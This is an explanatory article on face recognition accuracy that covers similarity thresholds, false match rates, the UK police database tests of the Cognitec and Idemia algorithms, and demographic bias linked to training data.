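# Errors in face recognition: flawed data and models versus adversarial attacks

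## How face recognition decides, and two sources of error

Face recognition software identifies whose face appears in a photograph or video frame. Most people use it when they unlock a phone or pass through an automated passport gate. Police forces use it to look for a suspect among millions of stored photographs. Woodrow Bledsoe and colleagues at Panoramic Research began working on the problem in the mid-1960s. In their system, a person marked the landmarks of a face by hand and a computer compared 20 distances derived from them. Takeo Kanade presented the first fully automatic system in his 1973 doctoral thesis, according to the US National Academies' review *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). After 2014, suppliers largely replaced their older methods with neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers that developers set by training on examples.

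Face recognition systems make both unintended and adversarial errors. Unintended errors come from the data used to build the model, the model itself or the photograph. Someone causes adversarial errors deliberately, for instance by altering a face, the light, the camera image or the training data. Both kinds arise in the same short series of steps.

### From photograph to similarity score

A detector first finds the face in the picture. Software then aligns it by rotating, cropping and resizing the image so that the eyes, nose and mouth always sit in about the same place. A phone camera may take a picture of 3,000 by 4,000 pixels, but the model typically receives a square of 112 by 112 or 256 by 256. At that size, skin pores and single hairs disappear, and the moles and scars that a human examiner would use to tell identical twins apart often disappear too.

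A neural network next turns the small square of pixels into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the face. It does this in layers, each of which weights and combines the values from the one before and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. No single number in the embedding stands for the width of a nose or the colour of an eye. Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, point out that the embedding blends every visible cue, including scars, expression and age, so it is hard to tell which of them produced a given match. An operator who gets a wrong match therefore cannot easily find out why.

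Comparing two faces then means comparing two lists. The comparison code treats each embedding as a point in a space of many dimensions and measures the distance between the points, or the angle between the lines that join them to the origin. It converts the result into a similarity score, with higher numbers for more similar faces. Two photographs of one person are never identical, so the code can only measure how alike they are, whereas a password check looks for an exact match. The score is not a probability. Developers choose their own scales, some from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or even 0 to 19,000, so scores from different algorithms are not comparable. The National Academies stress that a low score can mean either that the photographs show two different people or that they show the same person but one is blurred.

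In the last step, the system declares a match if the score is above a threshold. In verification, or 1:1 comparison, the system checks whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. In identification, or 1:N search, it compares one photograph, the probe, against a gallery of many stored photographs.

The accuracy of face recognition depends on how the developer trained the network. Training needs a large collection of photographs, each labeled with the identity of the person it shows. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) describes the simplest form, in which the developer feeds in two photographs at a time. The training procedure slightly adjusts the network's numbers, usually tens of millions of them, to raise the similarity score if the photographs show the same person and lower it if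 they show different people. After enough repetitions, photographs of the same person lie close together in the embedding space, far from photographs of other people.

A common version works on three photographs at once: two of the same person and one of somebody else. The procedure penalises the network unless the matching pair is closer than the non-matching pair by a fixed margin. The methods that now dominate give each person in the training set a direction in the embedding space and ask how far each photograph points away from its owner's direction. In a well-known method of this type, ArcFace, the penalty for one photograph is

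loss = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θⱼ) ) ]

where θ is the angle between the photograph and the direction of the right person, the θⱼ are its angles to everybody else in the training set, s is a scaling constant and m is the margin. Adding m makes the photograph look further from its owner than it really is. The network can reduce the penalty only by pulling the photograph in more tightly than a correct answer alone would require.

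The people in the training set are almost never the people the system will later have to recognize, so developers assume that the features that distinguish the training faces will also distinguish strangers. The largest public collection that Kim and colleagues list holds 42 million photographs of 2 million people, taken from the web. Because no one could check so many by hand, clustering software supplied many of the labels, and some are wrong. The National Academies add that developers rarely train on images from the place where a customer will use the system. Both problems arise before the system is in use and can cause unintended errors.

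### Error rates and the threshold

A face recognition system can make two kinds of error, whatever the cause. A false match occurs when it matches photographs of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that score below it.

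The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests. It measures both rates by running an algorithm on large sets of photograph pairs showing people whose identities it knows. Pairs used to measure false matches should show two people of similar age, sex and ethnicity, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). Pairing an old man with a young woman would make the test too easy.

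To see how the threshold works, suppose ten pairs of photographs of the same person score 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.77, 0.72, 0.68, 0.61, 0.55 and 0.42, and ten pairs of photographs of different people score 0.58, 0.47, 0.39, 0.33, 0.30, 0.26, 0.21, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.05.

| Threshold | Strangers who match | FMR | Genuine pairs that fail | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.58, 0.47 | 20% | none | 0% |
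| 0.50 | 0.58 | 10% | 0.42 | 10% |
| 0.60 | none | 0% | 0.55, 0.42 | 20% |

No threshold eliminates both errors, because one pair of strangers scores higher than two of the genuine pairs. Moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other. Only a better model or better photographs can shrink the overlap between the two lists.

The choice of threshold therefore depends on which mistake is worse for the operator. A bank that wants to keep impostors out will set it high and accept that some customers must try again. An agency with a team of reviewers may set it lower, to the point where the team can just keep up with the candidates. Either way, the operator normally sets one threshold for everyone, although error rates at a single threshold can differ widely between groups defined by race, sex or age.

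### Searching a gallery

A search multiplies the chances of a false match because the system compares the probe with every photograph in the gallery. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches, those for a person who is not in the gallery, that return at least one match above the threshold. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for a person who is in the gallery that fail to return that person above the threshold.

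If every comparison is independent and has the same FMR, the FPIR follows from school probability. The chance that one comparison gives no false match is 1 − FMR. The chance that all N comparisons give none is (1 − FMR)^N. The chance of at least one is what remains:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With an FMR of one in a million, the formula gives about a 10% chance of at least one false match in a search of 100,000 photographs, and a 63% chance in a search of a million. Searches of a million photographs produce one false match each on average, but some return two or more and 37% return none. When N × FMR is far below one, the chance of a false match is approximately N × FMR, so ten times as many photographs make a false match about ten times as likely.

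NIST gives the example of a casino with a gallery of 500 known cheats and a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is then 500 in a million, or one in 2,000. If 10,000 people walk in each day, the casino should expect five false alarms a day. If the system also catches one real cheat that day, five of the six alarms would be false.

To keep the FPIR at 0.1% in a gallery of 12 million, an algorithm that followed the formula would need an FMR of about one in 12 billion. The operator reaches that rate by raising the threshold, which also makes the system miss more true matches.

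The formula assumes that a search consists of N separate comparisons, but NIST warns that some products work differently. Some developers adjust each score using the other scores in the same search, so the result depends on who else is in the gallery. Others build the gallery into a graph or similar structure and never make all N comparisons. For some algorithms, the FPIR stays roughly flat as the gallery grows. The National Academies say that "a sizable minority" of search algorithms do something other than one-by-one comparison. The formula is the wrong model for these algorithms, and NIST advises testing search separately instead of inferring its performance from 1:1 results. The formula still gives a sound first guess when a buyer knows nothing else about a system.

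In criminal investigations, police have often searched without a similarity threshold. The system then returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, whether or not the right person is in the gallery. A search for someone who is not in the gallery therefore returns only wrong people, and accuracy depends on the officer who reads the list.

### Accuracy on good photographs in 2026

The best algorithms now make very few errors when subjects cooperate and the light is decent. In tests on police booking photographs, four developers tied for the lowest false non-match rate, 0.20% at a false match rate of one in 100,000. Twelve more had a rate of 0.21%, or 100 more failures per million genuine comparisons. These figures come from the October and November 2026 results of NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), as reported by the trade news site Biometric Update in *NIST FRTE 1:1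 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*.

Visa photographs, which follow a fixed standard, are easier still. The lowest FNMR for comparing two of them was 0.06% in the September results, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026). It was 0.14% when the second picture came from a border crossing. On pictures from self-service kiosks, one developer reached 0.53%, while the other leading entries were between 3.7% and 4%. These higher rates suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the camera and the pose.

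Searches of very large galleries remain harder. The French company Idemia's algorithm had an FNIR of 1.11% on booking photographs, in a gallery of 12 million people and at an FPIR of 0.1%. This was the best result in the test, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale*. At this strict threshold, the algorithm missed about one in 90 people who were in the gallery.

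These figures all come from the leading algorithms. An Iris ID algorithm that ranked 112th among more than 350 on border photographs had an FNMR of 1.08% at an FMR of one in a million (Biometric Update, *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*). That is about seven times the best rate on border photographs in September, so a buyer can learn little about a particular product from the claim that "face recognition is 99.8% accurate". NIST requires developers new to its search test to meet a minimum standard of accuracy in 1:1 verification (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

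### Outcome and cause

The rates above don't distinguish errors by cause. A false match raises the FMR by the same amount whether a stranger happened to look like the person in the stored photograph or tried to look like them. False matches and false non-matches can each be accidental or deliberate, which gives four cases.

| | Unintended error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| False match | A shop's camera matches a customer to a banned shoplifter who looks like her | A man wears printed eyeglass frames that make the system take him for a colleague |
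| False non-match | A passport gate rejects a traveller whose photograph is nine years old | A wanted man projects light onto his face so that a police search misses him |

The division of errors by cause is older than modern face recognition. According to *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019), Peter Neumann's *Computer-Related Risks* (1994) listed inadvertent mistakes and wilful misuse as separate sources of trouble. The usual reference for machine learning is *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), in which Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues tried to bring two separate bodies of work under one scheme. They counted more than 200 papers on adversarial attacks in the previous two years alone. In their scheme, an intentional failure is caused by an active adversary trying to subvert the system, while an unintentional failure occurs when a system produces "a formally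 correct but completely unsafe outcome". *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) adopted the scheme and listed distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, among the unintentional failures.

The scheme from Kumar and colleagues only partly fits face recognition. Its intentional failures include stealing a model or working out what private data went into it, and in those cases every match the system declares may be right. It defines unintentional failures as formally correct but unsafe outcomes, which is an odd description of a false match, because a false match is incorrect. One can say, though, that the software computed its score and applied its threshold exactly as designed. The question of whether anyone meant the failure to happen still applies to face recognition.

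A photograph alone often cannot show whether someone intended to cause an error. Singh, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias*, apply the same division to faces and note that people wear sunglasses, hats and scarves both with and without the intention of hiding. The images can be identical in both cases. The same problem arises with false matches between identical twins, who almost always score high against each other. A twin who unlocks a sibling's phone on purpose has caused an adversarial error without altering anything.

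The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, makes a similar distinction. It places duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include systems that identify people remotely by their faces but not those that only verify a claimed identity. Article 10 requires providers to use relevant and sufficiently representative training data, and to examine the data for biases likely to harm people's rights or lead to discrimination. Article 15, which covers how reliably systems work in use, addresses the two causes of error in separate paragraphs. One requires resilience against errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. The next requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter the system's behaviour, including by poisoning training data or designing inputs to make a model err. The Act therefore covers training data both as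 a source of bias and as a target of attack.

Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply to such systems from 2 August 2026. According to Biometric Update, the EU has since provisionally agreed to postpone the high-risk rules, including those for biometric systems. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, with 2 December 2027 as the latest starting date for this group.

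### Why the two kinds need different measurements

Unintended errors occur at a rate that can be measured over a population. If NIST finds an FMR of one in a million on a suitable set of photographs, an operator can multiply that rate by the expected number of comparisons to forecast the number of false alarms, as the casino did. The forecast holds as long as the people and photographs resemble those in the test.

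The false match rate (FMR) describes people who are making no effort to be mistaken for one another, so it does not limit what a determined attacker can achieve. An attacker searches for an alteration that pushes the score across the threshold, and needs to find only one. Researchers therefore report how often an attack succeeds, but this number means little unless they also state the attacker's knowledge and aims. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, while a black-box attacker does not. The attacker may aim to avoid being recognised (dodging) or to be recognised as a particular other person (impersonation). Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier.

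The risk from an adversarial attack also depends on what the attacker can alter. Singh and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which small shifts to facial landmarks defeated leading networks more than 98% of the time. The experimenters changed the digital image itself, which a person walking past a camera cannot do. This success rate also does not predict how many errors a given system will suffer in a year, because that depends on how many people attack it.

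Presentation attacks fall on the border between errors and correct results. In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a copy of a person's face, such as a photograph, an image on a screen or a mask. Suppose a thief holds a printed portrait of Anna up to her phone. The software compares the portrait with the stored photograph of Anna and returns a high score. The comparison is correct because both images show Anna, so it does not count as a false match under the definition of the FMR. The mistake is assuming that the person in the picture is the person in front of the camera.

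A stricter threshold does little to stop a good copy of a face, because the copy scores nearly as well as the original. A model that is better at matching poor photographs will also be better at matching poor copies. Manufacturers therefore add presentation attack detectors, which are software and sometimes extra sensors that look for signs of paper, a screen or a mask. Singh and colleagues report that these detectors can work perfectly on the kinds of copy used to build them but fail on new kinds.

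## False matches by race and sex in Britain's police photo search

When British police have a picture of a suspect but no name, they can search it against about 19 million custody photographs, which officers take of people they detain. The photographs are in the Police National Database, which holds intelligence shared by all UK forces. The face search dates from 2013, and police upgraded it in 2021. It runs on FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, an algorithm from the German company Cognitec. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, says in its *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system that forces make about 25,000 searches a month.

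The probe images come from CCTV, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media. The software returns the custody photographs that look most like the probe, and a trained operator compares them by eye. An investigating officer then checks any match the operator accepts. Police treat the result as intelligence, not evidence, so officers are supposed to find other support for it before they act.

The journalists Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office tested the upgraded algorithm in 2022. The upgraded algorithm returned seven times as many correct matches as before, but it also made more false matches for women than for men, and its performance varied between racial groups. In the winter of 2023 the Home Office commissioned an independent test from Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical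 Laboratory. The resulting report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), is dated October, and the Home Office published it in December.

### How the laboratory tested the algorithm

The laboratory reused photographs of 401 volunteers from a 2022 test of another company's algorithm. The volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets, a youth organisation. They stated their own ethnicity and gender. By ethnicity, 168 were white, 111 Black, 98 Asian, and 24 mixed or other. Each sat for a custody-style portrait. Nearly all also appeared in phone pictures, ordinary camera pictures and selfies, some indoors and some outdoors.

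The laboratory built the gallery from about 180,000 custody photographs of about 116,000 people, taken from the Metropolitan Police, London's main force. It contained about 30,000 photographs of women and 30,000 of men from each of three groups, Asian, Black and white. Real custody records contain far more white men than Black women. The balanced gallery gave every group the same number of possible lookalikes, so any difference in false matches should come mainly from the algorithm.

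The laboratory then added a portrait of each volunteer to the gallery and ran 3,513 mated searches, which look for someone whose portrait is in it. It also ran 3,914 non-mated searches, each with the volunteer's portrait removed.

With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches and second in two. It failed to process one photograph. Accuracy did not differ noticeably between groups. To also measure false matches, the laboratory repeated the analysis with thresholds from 0.90 down to 0.70.

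| Threshold | Right person returned | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

The averages for Black people combine very different rates for women and men. At a threshold of 0.80, 9.9% of non-mated searches for Black women returned a false match, against 0.4% for Black men. Among Asian people, men had the higher rate, 5.3% against 3.0% for women, though that difference could be due to chance. The FPIR also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

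### A worked example

Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women who are in the gallery and 1,000 for Black women who are not, then do the same for white women. At the laboratory's rates, the results would be as follows.

| Threshold | False matches, Black women | False matches, white women | Right person missed, Black women | Right person missed, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 716 | 149 | 3 | 5 |
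| 0.80 | 99 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 79 |

Black women get about five times as many false matches as white women at a setting of 0.70, and about 100 times as many at 0.80. Even though the ratio is higher at 0.80, Black women get over 600 fewer false matches there than at 0.70. Ratios between groups tend to grow as errors become rare, so a ratio means little without the underlying rates.

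The gap shrinks at high thresholds because of how the scores are distributed. Every non-mated search has a highest wrong score, which is the score of the stranger who looks most like the probe. These scores tend to be higher for Black women, largely because of training. Interpolation between the National Physical Laboratory's figures gives white women roughly the same FPIR at a threshold of 0.70 as Black women at 0.79, and the same at 0.75 as Black women at about 0.84, so the scores for Black women are about 0.09 higher. A threshold of 0.80 is above almost all the scores for white women but below some of the higher scores for Black women. A threshold of 0.90 is above the scores for both groups, so the difference no longer leads to false matches.

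Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 prevents false matches but also loses correct ones, and the balance varies by group. In the example, the change prevents 99 false matches for Black women and loses 93 correct ones, while for white women it prevents one false match and loses 65 correct ones. Across all volunteers, the share of mated searches that returned the right person fell from 99.0% to 91.9%. At 0.90 the algorithm found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people, so part of the inequality moved from false matches to missed ones. Black men, who had few false matches at 0.80, were the hardest group to find at 0.90, at 83.0%.

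An intermediate setting of 0.85 looks much better on these photographs. It would produce 12 false matches per 1,000 searches for Black women and none for white women, and the algorithm would still find the right person 97.4% of the time.

The 100 to 1 ratio is less certain than the existence of a difference. The white rate at 0.80 seems to rest on a single false match, since white volunteers account for roughly 1,640 of the non-mated searches and 0.04% of 1,640 is less than one. One more or one fewer false match would change the ratio greatly. The rate for Black women comes from only 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. Even 5% is far above the rate for white women, and the laboratory found less than one chance in 1,000 that a gap as large as the one between Black women and Black men would arise by luck.

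### Whom the police search for

A false match in these searches harms someone in the gallery, rather than the person in the CCTV picture, because police may begin to treat the person in the gallery as a suspect. The two people usually belong to the same demographic group. Who wrongly appears on the lists therefore depends on both how often the algorithm errs for each group and how often police search for members of that group.

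The National Physical Laboratory reweighted its non-mated searches to separate the effect of the algorithm's bias from the effect of who is searched for. With all six groups searched equally often and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory changed the mix of searches to match police arrests in England and Wales, white men made up 29% of the wrong candidates and Black women 9%. The share of searches that returned anyone fell from 34% to 13%, because most searches were now for white men, for whom the algorithm errs less. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does.

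Comparing each group's share of wrong candidates with its share of arrests shows the bias. White men account for about 69% of the arrests that the laboratory used but only 29% of the wrong candidates. Black women account for about 1% of the arrests and 9% of the wrong candidates, and Asian men for 7% and 27%. A police force that searched for people in proportion to arrests would wrongly list more white men than Black women in total, but each search for a Black woman would be much more likely to produce a false match.

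### From the test to the real database

The volunteers' photographs were sharp, well framed and mostly taken from the front, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Pictures from a shop's ceiling camera are often much worse. The laboratory warns that image quality can change the scores of both correct and false matches, so police may need a different threshold for each use.

The real gallery is also about 100 times larger than the test gallery. If the algorithm compared the probe with each photograph independently, an FPIR of 2.7% among 180,000 photographs would become about 94% among 19 million. This estimate is crude because FPIR does not rise this way for some search algorithms, and the real gallery holds many pictures of the same people. But it suggests that a threshold that gave no false matches in the test could give some in police use.

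False matches also depend on who is in the gallery. If the mix of people in custody photographs matches the mix of people arrested, about seven in ten photographs show white men, who would have far more lookalikes in the real database than in the test. The gap in false matches between white and Black people could then be narrower in police use than in the laboratory, although the test cannot show whether it is.

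The threshold that police use is also not public. The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, refused to disclose it to Wilding and Boffey. The Home Office wrote that at the operational setting the algorithm would return the right person in over 99% of searches, if that person was in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, that rate requires a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were large. This is hard to reconcile with the Home Office's description of the algorithm as more likely to list some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

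### The dispute over the threshold

Police leaders knew of the differences more than a year before the public did. According to Wilding and Boffey, who saw internal documents from the police chiefs' council, the chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained of getting fewer leads.

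The policing inspectorate dates both the notice to chief constables and the reversal to November 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. This differs slightly from the other account, but both could be right if the council decided in October and told the forces in November. Either way, the higher threshold lasted only weeks.

The forces complained because the higher threshold cut the share of searches producing a potential match from 56% to 14%. The council's documents describe a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" and record the forces' view that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit". There is a reasonable argument for their view, because a trained person looks at every candidate. A wrong face on the list takes up some of that person's time, whereas a missing face may deprive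 the investigation of its only lead.

The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many good leads the police lost. On the laboratory's clear photographs, even raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed only about seven correct matches in 100. If the real searches behaved the same way, most of the candidates that disappeared were wrong. CCTV pictures may behave differently, because a blurred picture of the right person can score below the new threshold. The inspectorate found that the change reduced both false and successful matches. To count the reduction in each, police would need to know who was in the pictures.

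Critics objected to the reversal and to the secrecy. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and that wrong matches also waste police time. The civil rights group Liberty (2025) called it "deeply troubling" that police kept using a system they knew to be biased. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, learned of the problem only a few days before the results came out, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

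Four members of the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee local police forces, wrote in a statement (APCC, 2025) that the technology had gone into use without adequate safeguards. They knew of no one it had harmed, but attributed this more to luck than to design.

### Officers as the safeguard

The case for a low threshold depends on officers rejecting the wrong faces. The laboratory did not test whether they do, because it measured only what the algorithm returned. The Home Office and police chiefs say training and manual checks are the main protection until they replace the software.

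An arrest soon afterwards cast doubt on those checks. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old British Asian software engineer, at home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a place more than 100 miles away that he had never visited. Officers held him for about ten hours and released him at around 2am. Prospect's *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that when they showed him the suspect's picture and he asked if it looked like him, they laughed at the lack of resemblance.

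Choudhury, who has a beard, told the Guardian that the man in the picture had none and looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin and a bigger nose. Police had Choudhury's photograph only because they had also mistakenly arrested him in 2021, according to Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error*.

Thames Valley Police, which was investigating the burglary, wrote to Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". It denied racial profiling, saying its officers had compared the pictures themselves. Choudhury is claiming damages from Thames Valley Police and from Hampshire's force, which made the arrest.

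One case cannot prove that the algorithm's unequal error rates led to an arrest, since the software also returns white people as false matches. The case shows that officers can look at a wrong candidate and accept it despite visible differences. In the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a database search by November 2025.

British police have also stopped or arrested the wrong people after using live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and compare them with a list of wanted people. In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a photograph of his brother, and officers detained and questioned him. The High Court dismissed his challenge to the force's policy in April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.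 In another case, police arrested a roofer at a live deployment, held him for 24 hours and took him to court before he cleared his name, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The Metropolitan Police's live cameras use an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, so Thompson's case is not evidence about Cognitec's algorithm.

### The inspection of November 2026

The government asked the policing inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine searches of stored photographs, and its inspectors reported in November 2026. They found that experienced investigators generally understood that a match needs other support, but some less experienced investigators did not know it was only intelligence. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspectors as saying that officers had relied on the software too heavily in a small number of cases,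 "which led to inappropriate investigative action".

A Home Office survey of 779 database users, published at the same time, found that nearly two thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the previous year. About a third of officers did not know that a match falls short of the legal standard for identification evidence, Biometric Update reports.

Records were too poor to show how often the checks fail. Each force is supposed to audit 1% of its searches. According to LBC, two forces in England and Wales had audited the right number and ten had done more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not get into the database, and 22 had sent incomplete figures or none. The inspectors could not be certain whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Given those gaps, the fact that no cases had been reported earlier is weak evidence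 that none occurred.

Police argue that the searches are useful, and forces now request more than 300,000 a year, but they generally could not show inspectors that the searches had improved their performance. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* nevertheless describes the technology as a valuable and proportionate tool when officers use it properly. The inspectorate made 16 recommendations, including national standards and better training for investigators. Big Brother Watch responded that there might be a place for such searches if the law limited them as it limits the use of DNA and fingerprints, but that police should stop using the current algorithm at biased settings.

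### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from Idemia to replace Cognitec's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and design. The algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 mated searches. On Idemia's scale, which differs from Cognitec's, the lowest score for a right match was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong one was 3,051. Any threshold between those scores would have given no false matches, no missed matches and no difference between groups.

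Outside that range, Idemia's algorithm showed differences between groups. At a threshold of 1,860, 10% of all searches for people not in the database returned a false match. The rate was 15.6% for Black women, about twice the 7.9% for white women. At its nearest comparable setting, Cognitec's algorithm had an overall rate of 13.1%, and its rate for Black women was 38.5%, 12 times the 3.2% for white women. At a very high threshold of 7,727, Idemia's algorithm found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of white people and 92.5% of Black people.

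The perfect result depends on a gap between the scores of right and wrong matches, which may disappear in real searches. A larger gallery raises the highest score among the wrong matches, and a poor search photo lowers the score of the right one. An Idemia algorithm did miss some people when NIST tested it with a far larger gallery. The Home Office says it will choose the settings using the laboratory's results and other evidence, and will monitor the system in use.

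The government also plans a law requiring police to produce independent evidence that their software does not discriminate by age, gender or race, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. That evidence would need to cover the threshold police use, because the Cognitec and Idemia algorithms both show no false matches for any group at one threshold and unequal rates at another.

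In December 2025 the Home Office expected to begin operational tests of the Idemia algorithm early in 2026. By late 2026 it planned to make the algorithm available to police forces in 2027. The inspectorate has recommended that the new national system be running by December 2027.

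## Training data and unequal false match rates

Cognitec's algorithm tends to give two different Black women a higher similarity score than two different white women, which is why it returned more false matches for Black women in the British tests. Most face recognition algorithms have similar gaps. The usual explanation is that developers train them mainly on photographs of white people. Researchers have tested this by changing the training photographs, and found that the gaps change but that using equal numbers of photographs from each group does not remove them.

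### One threshold, displaced scores

Suppose an algorithm's scores for pairs of strangers in group A follow a normal, bell-shaped curve. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread, and about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average. If the operator sets the threshold 4 standard deviations above the average, about one in 32,000 scores exceeds it, and that proportion is group A's FMR.

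Group B's scores have the same spread as group A's but average half a standard deviation higher. The threshold is therefore only 3.5 standard deviations above group B's average, and group B's FMR is about 7 times group A's. Group C's scores average a full standard deviation higher than group A's, and its FMR is about 43 times group A's.

| Threshold, in standard deviations above A's average | FMR, group A | FMR, group B | FMR, group C |
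|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00135 | 0.0062 (5 times A's) | 0.023 (17 times) |
| 4 | 0.000032 | 0.00023 (7 times) | 0.00135 (43 times) |
| 5 | 0.00000029 | 0.0000034 (12 times) | 0.000032 (110 times) |

These figures are only an illustration, because real scores need not follow a normal curve, especially at the extremes where false matches occur. But they show how a small shift between two groups' scores can cause a large gap in false match rates, even when the curves overlap by about 80%, as those for groups A and B do. As in the British tests, a higher threshold means fewer false matches for every group but a larger ratio between the groups' rates.

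The spread of scores matters too. A group with the same average as A but a spread 10% wider would have about four times A's FMR at a threshold of 4. Equalizing the groups' averages may therefore still leave their error rates very different.

According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, such displacement can occur when the training photographs include too few people from a group. The resulting differences in false match rates between groups appear even with excellent photographs. Differences in missed match rates depend much more on the photograph, including how well the lighting and camera suit a person's skin tone.

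### What NIST found in 2019

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers. They used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from four US government collections: police booking photographs, immigration benefit application photographs, visa photographs and border-crossing photographs. The booking photographs came with a record of race. The other collections listed only country of birth, so the team used it as a stand-in for race and included only 24 countries that have had little long-distance immigration.

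False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the application photographs, people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the highest false match rates and Eastern Europeans the lowest. For most algorithms, women's false match rates were two to five times men's. Children and old people also had more false matches than middle-aged adults.

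Missed matches followed a different pattern. Black people had the lowest false non-match rate of any group on booking photographs, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others on border-crossing photographs. Grother and colleagues link this difference to image quality, since police take booking photographs with a setup designed to work for all races.

In NIST's 2019 report, some algorithms developed in China gave few false matches for East Asian faces, sometimes fewer than for white ones. Researchers had noticed in 2011 that an algorithm's country of origin affects which faces it handles best. A developer's location roughly indicates whose photographs it trained on, so the Chinese results are the report's strongest evidence that training data matters. Patrick Grother said in NIST's announcement that the results were an encouraging sign that "more diverse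 training data may produce more equitable outcomes". But NIST did not train any algorithms or investigate causes, and Chinese and American products differ in more than their training photographs.

A few developers, including Idemia and NEC, supplied algorithms with no detectable gap in false matches between groups when searching a gallery, where an algorithm can adjust each score using the others. A developer can therefore sometimes correct skewed scores without removing the cause.

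### Worst group and best group

NIST also publishes a summary table for 1:1 algorithms, which it updated in March 2025. For each algorithm, NIST sets a threshold that gives an overall FMR of 0.00003, then measures the FMR in each of 50 groups formed by combining five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes.

In the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of the table, the most accurate algorithm had an FMR of about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65, 358 times as high. Across the ten best algorithms, West Africans had on average about 23 times as many false matches as Eastern Europeans, women had 4.6 times as many as men, and people over 65 had 2.9 times as many as those aged 20 to 35.

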